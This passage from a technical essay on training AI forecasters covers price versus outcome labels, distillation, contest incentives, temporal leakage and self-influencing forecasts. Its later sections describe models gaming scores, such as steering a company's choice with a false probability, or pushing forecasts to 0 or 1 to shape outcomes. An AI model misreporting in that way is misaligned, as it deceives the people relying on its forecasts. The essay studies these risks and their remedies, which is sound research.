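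- 0.2139/n from outcomes
- 0.0025 + 0.0330/n from prices

Training on the biased prices produces a more accurate forecast than training on outcomes when there are fewer than about 72 mergers, and a less accurate one when there are more. Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a simulation, and recommend training on prices for questions with few close parallels and on outcomes for questions with many.

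A blend has some of the advantages of both. At the time of a merger announcement, Jajal and colleagues give the price a weight of 30%. With our biased price, the same blend would teach

0.3 × 0.74 + 0.7 × 0.69 = 0.705

and the variance of the label would fall from 0.2139 to 0.122. They take the price from a week after the forecast date, so that traders have had time to absorb the news, and reduce its weight to zero as the deal approaches its resolution.

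Removing the price from the labels worsened the system's Brier score from 0.151 to 0.181. The score's miscalibration component roughly doubled, from 0.039 to 0.081. The forecasts separated safe deals from risky ones slightly better without the price, so the whole benefit of including it came from better calibration.

That Brier score is weighted so that deals that ended badly for shareholders, about one in seven, carry half of the total weight. Jajal and colleagues also repeat such deals in the training data, so that each counts 1.65 times. In our merger example, repeating failures at that rate would lower the average label from 0.69 to 0.57. Their system scored better with the repetition than without it, but the weighted score favours forecasts that lean towards failure.

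### Levy's experiments

Levy wanted to know how much a model loses by seeing outcomes instead of probabilities. No real question has a known probability, so the thesis uses a substitute: school arithmetic problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. Levy treats each answer as a hidden probability, so a problem with the answer 60 stands for an event with a 60% chance. A small open model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, then trained in three ways:

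- With true probabilities, the reward depended on the distance between the model's answer and 60.
- With sampled outcomes, a program first replaced the 60 by 100 with probability 0.6 and by 0 otherwise, and the reward depended on the distance from that.
- With format reward only, the model earned a reward for laying out its answer correctly, whatever the answer was.

Levy measured how often the model gave the original answer. The share was about 0.75 with true probabilities and 0.675 with only a format reward. With sampled outcomes, it averaged 0.65 after 512 examples, with a standard deviation of 0.025 between runs. Levy concludes that in most cases the noise was "actively harmful".

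The advantage of true probabilities is clear, at four standard deviations. The evidence of harm is weaker, since 0.65 is only one standard deviation below 0.675. The measure is also strict for a forecasting test. It counts an answer of 59 as wrong when the hidden probability is 60%, although that error worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

These runs also divided rewards by their standard deviation, a flaw that Levy regrets in the October 2026 note. When a group's forecasts are close together, the division pulls them towards the median label instead of the average. In the merger, the median outcome is 1 and the median price is 0.83, so the flaw harms training on outcomes more than training on prices. The simulation probably exaggerates the disadvantage of training on outcomes as a result.

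Encouraged by the simulation, Levy trained Qwen models of three sizes on the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on Polymarket. Another AI system summarised the relevant news for each question, and the label was the current price. The reward was the forecast's expected logarithmic score if the price were the true probability. A forecast of 50% scores −0.69 whatever the price.

| Model | Before training | After training |
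|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | −0.62 | – |

All three sizes overtook Claude, a much larger model from Anthropic. They also levelled off in the same range, which Levy attributes to the summaries. One summary included the wrong conclusion that a market on the Israel–Iran ceasefire would have resolved Yes, and the trained model's forecast was 100%, while the price was 0.6%. With longer summaries, Claude improved more than the small models did.

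The October note also reports that the market price, or a figure close to it, leaked into four of the 512 short summaries. Levy calculates that these could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039. Even if all four were among the last 128 questions, which Levy used for the final comparison, the limit would be 0.16, less than the trained models' lead of 0.2 to 0.3 over Claude. Levy regrets not testing on later questions than those used for training.

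Closeness to market prices was both the training reward and the measure of success. The results show that a small model can learn to estimate market prices from a short news summary, which would be useful on questions that have no market. They do not show that it predicts events better than Claude, which was not trained to match Polymarket prices. Any score based on closeness to prices would also penalize an insider who rightly disagreed with the market. Scoring both models on how the questions resolved would have shown which one predicted better.

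### From prices back to resolutions

Levy later went back to training on outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, a blog post about the work that followed the thesis, says that prices make stable training easier because they contain less randomness, but that they also introduce "limits and biases". Training on heavily traded markets quickly improved forecasts of similar questions but carried over poorly to others. The post suggests that popular questions attract much online commentary, so the model learns to look up somebody else's forecast instead of reasoning for itself, which fails on questions nobody has written about.

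The new system let the model search for evidence, including archived web pages and old versions of Wikipedia articles, through tools that hid anything published after the forecast date. According to the post, DeepSeek V3.1 trained this way clearly beat much larger commercial models on 100 questions from a Metaculus tournament, but it did not beat the best forecasting systems built around several models.

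The switch of labels cannot explain all of the improvement, because the model and its tools also changed and the post advises against dividing by the standard deviation. But the results are still evidence against the thesis's earlier suggestion that outcomes are too noisy to learn from efficiently. The post compares the problem to ordinary language-model training, in which the next word is sometimes a typing error. Developers start with large updates and gradually shrink them, so that random errors average out.

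### Historical frequencies as labels

A developer without market prices can sometimes estimate probabilities from past cases. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) does this for American football, where the task is to give a team's probability of winning partway through a game.

They first rewarded the model according to who won. This failed because a single game's result is a noisy target and because the updates damaged the reasoning the model wrote before its forecast. Neither problem is inevitable, since the larger training runs in the previous section did learn from outcomes while reasoning. But football makes the noise worse because every play in a game shares one final result, so a hundred plays from one game provide much less information than a hundred separate games.

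Singh and colleagues then replaced the result with the historical win rate of teams in the same game state. If 138 of 200 such teams had won, the label would be 0.69. Its variance around the long-run rate would be only 0.69 × 0.31 / 200, or about 0.001.

To protect the model's reasoning, they either had the model answer directly or applied the training updates only to the final probability. A 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly became as well calibrated as the betting market, and better calibrated than a leading general-purpose model not trained on the task.

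The market still had a slightly better Brier score. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to live information from the game that their model did not receive. Their evidence is that the trained model, the general-purpose model and a simple table of historical rates had the same Brier score with the same inputs. These forecasters are quite different, so the inputs probably limited their scores, although all three could be missing the same pattern. A more direct test would be to give the model the live information and check whether the gap closes.

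The tie with the table also shows a limitation of this kind of label, which is that a historical rate reflects only the facts that define the game state. If the model also read that the quarterback had just been injured, training on the label would teach it to ignore the news, just as training on the 85% closing rate would teach a merger forecaster to ignore the filings. The method is better suited to football, where thousands of past plays resemble the current one, than to forecasting the decisions of a regulator with a few dozen past votes.

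### Teachers that see more than the student

The labels can also come from a model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to reproduce the output of a "teacher". The teacher may see privileged information, meaning information the student will not have when it is deployed. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the field, traces the theory of learning from privileged information to 2009. In many recent systems, including those in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the teacher and student are the same model, and only the teacher's prompt includes the extra information.

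In forecasting, the obvious privileged information is what happened later. Lee and colleagues propose using the model's own later forecast as a label for its earlier one. For example, the December forecast, made after the regulator has announced its vote, would be the training label for the October forecast. This would work even for questions that never resolve cleanly, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English teaching.

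If the December forecasts are 0.9 and 0.2, training on them moves the October forecast toward their weighted average, 0.69. Errors in the December forecasts carry over to October unless they cancel out. A model that wrongly treated every approved deal as certain would produce labels of 1 and 0.2, and training on those labels would lead it to report 0.76 in October.

### When the student learns false certainty

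The result also depends on how training measures the distance between student and teacher. Most systems use one of two versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the logarithmic score's penalty for misreporting. The forward version treats the teacher's probability t as the correct one and the student's probability p as the report. The reverse version swaps them:

p ln(p/t) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − t))

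*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves that under the forward version, the best student matches the average of the teacher's probabilities, given what the student can see. The remaining loss equals the information the teacher's answers carry about the hidden facts. For a teacher that has seen the vote, this is 0.241 nats, which equals the value calculated earlier for knowing the vote.

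Setting the slope of the reverse version to zero shows that the student instead learns the average of the teacher's log odds, ln(t/(1 − t)). These grow in magnitude without limit as t approaches 0 or 1.

| What the teacher has seen | Teacher's probability | Student, forward | Student, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vote | 0.90 or 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| The outcome | 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
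| The outcome | 0.999 or 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.93 |

With the reverse version, a more certain teacher produces a more certain student, although the student's evidence has not changed.

These figures assume that the student's forecast is the probability it gives to the word "yes". Most AI forecasters write a number instead, and then even the forward version can produce poor forecasts. A student that learns to imitate the teacher's text will randomly write "0.9" 70% of the time and "0.2" the other 30%. Its expected Brier score is 0.317, worse than always answering 0.5. A developer can recover 0.69 by averaging many answers, but not by taking their median, which will usually be 0.9. Developers also often set a low temperature, which makes a model favour its most likely wording. At a temperature of 0.2, this student would write "0.9" about 99% of the time.

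### Measured overconfidence

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how stated confidence changes when the teacher has seen a worked example or a correct solution. The questions had fixed answers, and the models stated how likely each answer was to be correct. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B.

| Task and training | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
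|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, before training | 31.0% | 89.7% | +58.7 points |
| Science questions, after distillation | 49.1% | 97.2% | +48.1 points |
| Science questions, corrected method | 50.0% | 38.2% | −11.8 points |
| Using software tools, before training | 64.7% | 97.1% | +32.4 points |
| Using software tools, after distillation | 67.6% | 99.6% | +32.0 points |
| Using software tools, corrected method | 70.6% | 69.9% | −0.7 points |

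Zhang and colleagues' eight comparisons cover two models, two tasks and two forms of distillation. Average confidence rose in all eight, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between them shrank. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say that distillation makes overconfidence worse. The clearer harm is that confidence can stop being useful for telling good answers from bad ones. On the tool task, the probability that a correct answer received higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 0.396 to 0.085, because nearly every answer received a confidence close to 1.

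In their correction, the student still learns its reasoning from the teacher, but its confidence label is the share of its own attempts at the question that succeeded without the extra information. Eight attempts per question were enough. The correction worked less well for the other model, Olmo-3-7B, which remained up to 23 points overconfident.

The method would help little with the merger. If the student answers "yes, it will close" eight times, all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, because they share one hidden vote and one outcome. The label is still 1 or 0, as noisy as the resolution. Only training on many different mergers can average out the noise from the vote.

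### What a well-informed teacher cannot pass on

Averaging a teacher's advice over what the student can't see gives the right probability, but it can be useless for learning a sequence of actions. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a task in which the student must write a string of identical binary digits. The student begins by writing digits at random, so with ten digits it succeeds about once in 500 attempts. The teacher sees one hidden random digit and always succeeds by repeating it. The student's earlier digits reveal nothing about the hidden one, so at every step the teacher's advice averages out to half zeros and half ones. The student was already writing digits that way, so it learns nothing. It could have succeeded every time by repeating its own first digit, but the teacher never demonstrates this.

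A forecaster that searches for evidence faces a similar problem. A teacher with access to the vote's result doesn't need to search for the article on the staff's recommendation, so a student that copies the teacher's searches would not learn to search for it. The student's information gap would remain even if it learned to report 0.69, the correct probability given the evidence it had.

Some systems therefore train the student to copy the teacher only where the teacher relies little on information the student lacks. Hossain and colleagues do this for mathematics. When Qwen3-1.7B resumed its own failed solutions partway through, it reached the right answer in 37% of cases, and in 77% if it could see the reference solution. For solutions that had originally succeeded, the figures were 95% and 99%. The team therefore trains only on attempts that reach the correct answer, where the teacher relies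 less on the reference solution. *Learning from the Future* (2026) trains a product recommender with a teacher that sees what each user did later. The method leaves out the teacher's guidance where it differs too much from what the user's past behavior supports.

Both filters would be dangerous for a merger forecaster, because the student would learn the average of a biased selection of cases. In mathematics, a wrong answer shows that the reasoning went wrong, but a deal can fail after a good forecast of 0.69. If the student leans towards yes every time and training keeps only the attempts that proved right, every failed deal is discarded and the average label becomes 1. A filter on disagreement could keep the insider's 0.9, which is 0.21 away from 0.69, and discard the 0.2, which is 0.49 away. Lee and colleagues' suggestion of using later market prices when they are close to 0 or 1 has the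 same weakness. With a cutoff of 0.1 from either end, it keeps the price of 0.9 after a yes vote and drops the price of 0.2 after a no.

### Hindsight in real merger forecasts

Jajal and colleagues used a teacher with hindsight to train their merger forecaster. After each historical deal ended, an AI agent wrote an analysis of what had happened and which early signs had mattered. The teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then wrote a report as if on the original forecast date. It could use the analysis to decide which facts to emphasise, but had to base every claim on documents from before that date. They trained the student, GPT-4o, on these reports and the blended labels described above.

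Even a report that contains no facts from after the forecast date can reveal the outcome through what it emphasizes. If a deal collapsed because its lender withdrew, the teacher will focus on the lender's weak finances, but if the deal closed, the teacher will focus on the regulator's record of approvals. Either report makes the outcome look more predictable than it was. The information available to the student at the forecast date doesn't show which emphasis will prove right, so the student might pick one and report an overconfident probability based on it.

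The results suggest that the benefit outweighed this risk, probably because some lessons hold across deals. Without hindsight in the reports, the weighted Brier score worsened from 0.151 to 0.183 and the miscalibration part from 0.039 to 0.062. In one test, adding opposition from a major shareholder to a deal's file cut the trained system's forecast from 82% to 54%, while rumours of financing trouble cut it by only one point. A student that learns which warnings matter can apply that lesson to a new deal, where such warnings are also visible. The numerical labels also came from outcomes and prices rather than the teacher's confidence, except for the split between deals that closed as agreed and deals that ended in a higher bid.

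## When the incentives favour a different report

A forecaster can learn to report 0.69 from either outcomes or unbiased prices, but only if no other report is rewarded more. As explained earlier, the forecaster must aim only for the best average score, its evidence must contain no later facts, and its report must not affect the event. In practice, any of these conditions can fail.

### A hundred mergers and one vote

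Suppose 100 mergers all depend on the same secret vote, in which the regulator decided whether to relax its general policy. As before, the vote was yes with probability 0.7, and each deal closes with probability 0.9 after a yes and 0.2 after a no, so the evidence supports a probability of 0.69 for each deal. A contest offers one prize for the best average Brier score. Each of its three contestants chooses one probability and reports it for all 100 deals.

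| Report on every deal | Average score after a yes | Average score after a no | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.134 | 0.400 | 0.214 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.650 | 0.258 |
| 0.20 | 0.580 | 0.160 | 0.454 |

The gambler who reports 0.9 has a worse expected score than the honest contestant, but beats them whenever the vote was yes, which is 70% of the time. When the third contestant also competes, the honest contestant almost never wins, because one of the two gamblers has guessed the vote correctly. Adding more mergers would not help the honest contestant, since they would all depend on the same vote. If each merger had its own vote, the honest contestant would beat the 0.9 gambler about 99% of the time over 100 mergers.

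Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that AI benchmarks have this weakness. In their example, a system is asked in September 2024 to forecast American politics and economics for 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election, so the system's best chance of topping the ranking is to assume one winner and answer everything else accordingly. They doubt that current models do this on purpose, because their answers are not consistent enough. But the same thing can happen unintentionally if a developer tests many models with different leanings and keeps the top scorer. That model has probably guessed the election right, and its score overstates its skill.

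A shared vote also distorts training, even under a proper score. If the vote was yes, about 90 of the 100 deals close, and the model learns to report 0.9 for such deals. It will then be overconfident about deals that depend on the next policy vote, because the 100 deals reflect the result of only one vote.

### Prizes and league tables

Contests can reward exaggeration even when the questions are unrelated. The winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on the data-science site Kaggle modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five numerical questions, with prizes for the top three. Honest forecasts won a prize 13.5% of the time. Distorting two of the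 five forecasts raised this to 17.3%. In tournaments of about ten questions or more, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

A league table of average Brier scores also rewards people for skipping hard questions. To protect their ranking, someone who averages 0.16 should skip our merger even if they know that 0.69 is the right forecast, because their expected score on it would be 0.2139, which is worse than their average. Organisers can prevent this by making everyone answer every question.

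Sempere and Lawsen also found that the scoring formula on several platforms, including Good Judgment's public site, was not proper. It averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days a question stayed open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves No after a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score, but if it does not, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who reports p in those weeks expects them to cost

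0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

This is lowest at p = 0.74, although the right forecast is 0.1. A developer who collects a model's forecasts on many dates would create the same incentive by first averaging them within each question. Giving every date equal weight, however early the question resolves, removes the incentive.

### What contest organisers can change

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, so that no single hidden event decides all of them. With five periods, each with 100 mergers and its own vote, the 0.9 gambler would beat the honest contestant overall only if all five votes were yes, which has a probability of 0.7⁵, or 17%. The method needs a lot of historical data, and an event on the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic would still affect nearly every question in its period.

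Another remedy is to pick the winner by lottery, with better odds for better scores. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) propose this in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, where they prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can always make honesty strictly the best policy. With two contestants, each one's chance of winning is one half plus half of its lead in average Brier score. The honest forecaster would beat the 0.9 gambler 52.2% of the time, even though all the mergers share one vote. But the lottery barely favours the better forecaster, and among 100 contestants nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2%.

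*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) studies a lottery in which a forecaster's odds of winning rise exponentially with their total score. The paper proves that this lottery keeps reports close to honest and usually picks one of the best forecasters, provided that each question is strongly linked to only a limited number of others. If that limit doubles, the theorem requires four times as many questions, and if one fact decides every answer, no number of questions is enough. Even with ten contestants and unrelated questions, the theorem requires over a million questions for a 95% chance of picking a forecaster within 0.05 of the best, although far fewer may be enough in practice.

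These failures do not make 0.9 a better forecast, so the prize needs to change. In training, a developer can reward each forecast by its own score, with no bonus for finishing first. The division by the standard deviation in standard GRPO acts like such a bonus, because it favours the forecast that wins more often.

### Evidence from after the forecast date

Developers test models on past events to find out how well they would have forecast at the time. Leakage spoils the test, and a small amount is enough. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe it as a pull towards the outcome:

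leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1. The pull multiplies the forecast's error by 1 − w and its Brier score by (1 − w)². If w is one half, the merger forecast becomes 0.845 when the deal closes and 0.345 when it does not, and the expected score falls from 0.2139 to 0.0535. Even an insider who had seen the vote would average a worse score, 0.1110. The leaked score therefore measures a credence nobody could have held at the time, because the forecast depends on how the deal ended.

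Search results are one way later information can leak to a forecaster. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took about 390 resolved Metaculus questions and used two search engines to look for pages from before each question opened. They then used a language model to check the pages for information from after that date.

| Share of questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
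|---|---|---|
| gave a strong hint or the answer | 71% | 81% |
| gave the answer | 41% | 55% |

The leaks took several forms:

- A missile database dated from 2017, but its editors had added launches up to 2023.
- A 2016 article had a sidebar about a missile launch in December 2023.
- A page claimed that its last update was in 2020, yet mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

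To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues gave the model gpt-oss-120b different sets of these pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with only the pages that gave strong hints or answers. All 93 questions had at least one page that gave the answer, so the effect on an ordinary set of questions would be smaller.

Old pages can leak information even if nobody has edited them. When Paleka and colleagues searched pages from before December 2018 for "wuhan", the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the pandemic began. The search engine had ranked old pages using present-day interests.

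The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose a developer in 2025 tests a model on the 2021 question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark and 10% in another revealed their answers this way. Questions that developers write afterwards from news stories have a related problem. Hardly anyone would ask whether police will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit unless they had found one. On one set of news-based questions with four options each, where guessing would give 25% accuracy, a small language model from 2021 trained on similar questions reached up to 80% without reading any documents.

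Finally, the model may remember the outcome from its training text. Developers often check for this by comparing scores on questions that resolved before and after the model's training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They compared five leading models' scores on older and newer questions, all of which resolved at least 30 days after the model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorised an answer. Four of them still did significantly better on the older questions, which auditors would take as a sign of leakage. A model legitimately knows more about the months just after its cutoff than about later ones.

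A better check is to compare a model's forecasts with ones made before the events happened, as Zhang and Stadie did for GPT-5.5 using earlier forecasts from related models. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 Brier points larger for events just before its December 2025 cutoff than for events just after it, which suggests leakage. They found no significant leakage in five other models, but their tests could have missed effects smaller than roughly 0.05 to 0.1. They also planted leaks by training a model on news-style documents that stated outcomes. One document per question improved its score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063.

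### What leaked evidence teaches

In training, leakage can change the number that a model learns to report. Suppose the training documents include web pages about past mergers, and half of the failed deals have a page that somebody later updated to mention the collapse. Among mergers with no such mention, the share that closed is

0.69 / (0.69 + 0.155) = 0.82

The model learns to report 0.82 when no page mentions a collapse. On live questions the deal has not failed yet, so no page mentions a collapse and the model reports 0.82 every time, although only 69% of the deals close.

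*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore later facts does not reliably stop it from using them. The paper instead proposes splitting the model's reasoning into separate claims, checking when each became known, and having the model write a new forecast from the claims that pass. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching copies of web pages saved before the outcome. This keeps out later edits, but a live search engine can still rank the saved pages using later knowledge. Paleka and colleagues suggest simple keyword ranking, which avoids that problem but finds relevant pages less reliably. They also point out that filters can make a test too easy. If a misleading article was later updated, a filter that discards it spares the model an error it might have made at the time.

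The safest test uses questions about events that have not happened yet, but then the developer has to wait for the answers. For tests on past events, Zhang and Stadie propose estimating how much leakage improved the Brier score and adding that amount back.

Leakage is no reason to change the target either. A leaked answer is part of the model's evidence, so a proper score should reward the model for using it. The developer has to remove the leaked answer from the evidence, because no change to the scoring rule can correct for it.

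### Forecasts that change the event

Suppose a different pair of companies plan to merge, and their lenders trust a well-known AI forecaster. The higher its forecast, the more willing they are to fund the deal, so if it reports p, the deal closes with probability 0.2 + 0.6p. If it reports 0.9, the probability is 0.74. Only a report of 0.5 matches the resulting probability, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

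The expected Brier score works out as

0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p)

The expected score is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.20 at p = 0 or p = 1, so the only report that equals the probability it produces is also the worst one available. As before, the expected score is q(1 − q) plus the penalty (p − q)², where q is the event's probability, but here the report also changes q(1 − q). Reporting 0 instead of 0.5 lowers q from 0.5 to 0.2, which makes the outcome easier to predict. This reduces q(1 − q) from 0.25 to 0.16, a larger change than the added penalty of 0.04. The logarithmic score has the same problem in a milder form, since its best reports are about 0.17 and 0.83, which make the true probabilities 0.30 and 0.70.

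Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that every strictly proper rule fails in some cases of this kind. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring report almost never comes true exactly. They also limit how wrong it can be. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the error is at most

L × |p − 0.5|

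where L is the most that the event's probability can move per unit change in the report. A weak influence therefore does little damage. If our original merger became one percentage point likelier for every ten-point rise in the forecast, and 0.69 were the report that came true, the best-scoring report would be 0.71.

Whether a model learns to exploit its influence depends on how it is trained. When it trains on past events, its reports cannot change the recorded outcomes. On live events, the developer can repeatedly retrain it to match how often deals closed after its previous reports. In the example, this would move the report from 0.9 to 0.74, then to 0.64 and 0.59, and eventually to 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this kind lead to forecasts that come true or nearly do. But if the developer publishes the model's forecasts and rewards each one according to its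 eventual score, reports of 0 and 1 score better on average, so training favours them. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that even a model trained only on past events might start to steer outcomes once it knows that people act on its forecasts.

### Better incentives for influential forecasters

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that can bring the best report as close to the truth as one likes, but these rules are impractical. With the influence in our example, a rule that keeps the error below one percentage point must weight accuracy near 2/3 over 1,000 times as heavily as accuracy near 1/2. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

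A simpler idea is to ask for conditional forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this gives the forecaster a well-defined target. If a forecast affects the deal only through the lenders' decision, it does not change the probability that the deal closes if they pay, or the probability that it closes if they withdraw.

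But the forecaster may now gain by influencing the decision. Suppose a company will accept whichever of two bids the forecaster considers likelier to close. Bid A has a 50% chance of closing and bid B has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports these probabilities honestly, the company picks A and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the company picks B and the expected score improves to 0.1875. Nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false, because that deal never goes ahead.

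Hudson proposes using two forecasters and scoring each by how far it outscores the other. The company takes the higher of the two forecasts for each bid. If one forecaster falsely says 20% for A and the other honestly says 50%, the company still picks A and the first forecaster falls behind by 0.09 on average. A forecaster gains nothing by pushing the company towards an easier question, because that helps both forecasters equally. In small experiments, this scoring prevented models from learning to steer decisions and could remove the habit from models that already had it. The main proof assumes both forecasters know the true probabilities, which they rarely do.

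Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring forecasters only on the misreporting penalty, (p − q)², and estimating it from several outcomes under the same forecast. In the lender example, the penalty would then be 0.04 for a report of 0 and zero for a report of 0.5. The estimate requires at least two comparable cases, and an unusual merger provides only one.

### When the target itself is unclear

When a forecast influences the outcome, it can also be unclear which probability to report, a problem that contests and leakage don't create. The forecaster should report the credence that its evidence supports given that it publishes that number, but several numbers may meet this condition, or none. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, where readers withdraw more money when the forecast is higher. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each match the resulting probability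 of a run. The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have equally good expected Brier scores, both better than that of 0.6, but the bank would probably survive if the AI published 0.1 and probably fail if it published 0.9. Boeken and colleagues give an example with no correct forecast. If officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many COVID-19 cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works, then a high forecast prevents the cases and a low one allows them.

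No scoring rule can determine which forecast the bank's customers should see. Whoever commissions the forecast has to make that choice or ask a different question, such as how likely a bank run is if nobody reads the forecast.

A forecast can influence only the part of an event that is still open, so in the original merger it can't change the vote, which has already happened. Suppose lenders' reactions to the forecast could move the chance of closing after a yes vote anywhere between 0.8 and 0.95, but could not change the 0.2 chance after a no. With a 0.7 probability of a yes vote, the overall probability of closing would stay between 0.62 and 0.725. If the question were only whether the regulator voted yes, the forecast would have no influence on the outcome, and a proper score would reward a report of 0.7 however many people read it. The forecast could still affect when the regulator announces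 the result, because officials who read it could change the date.
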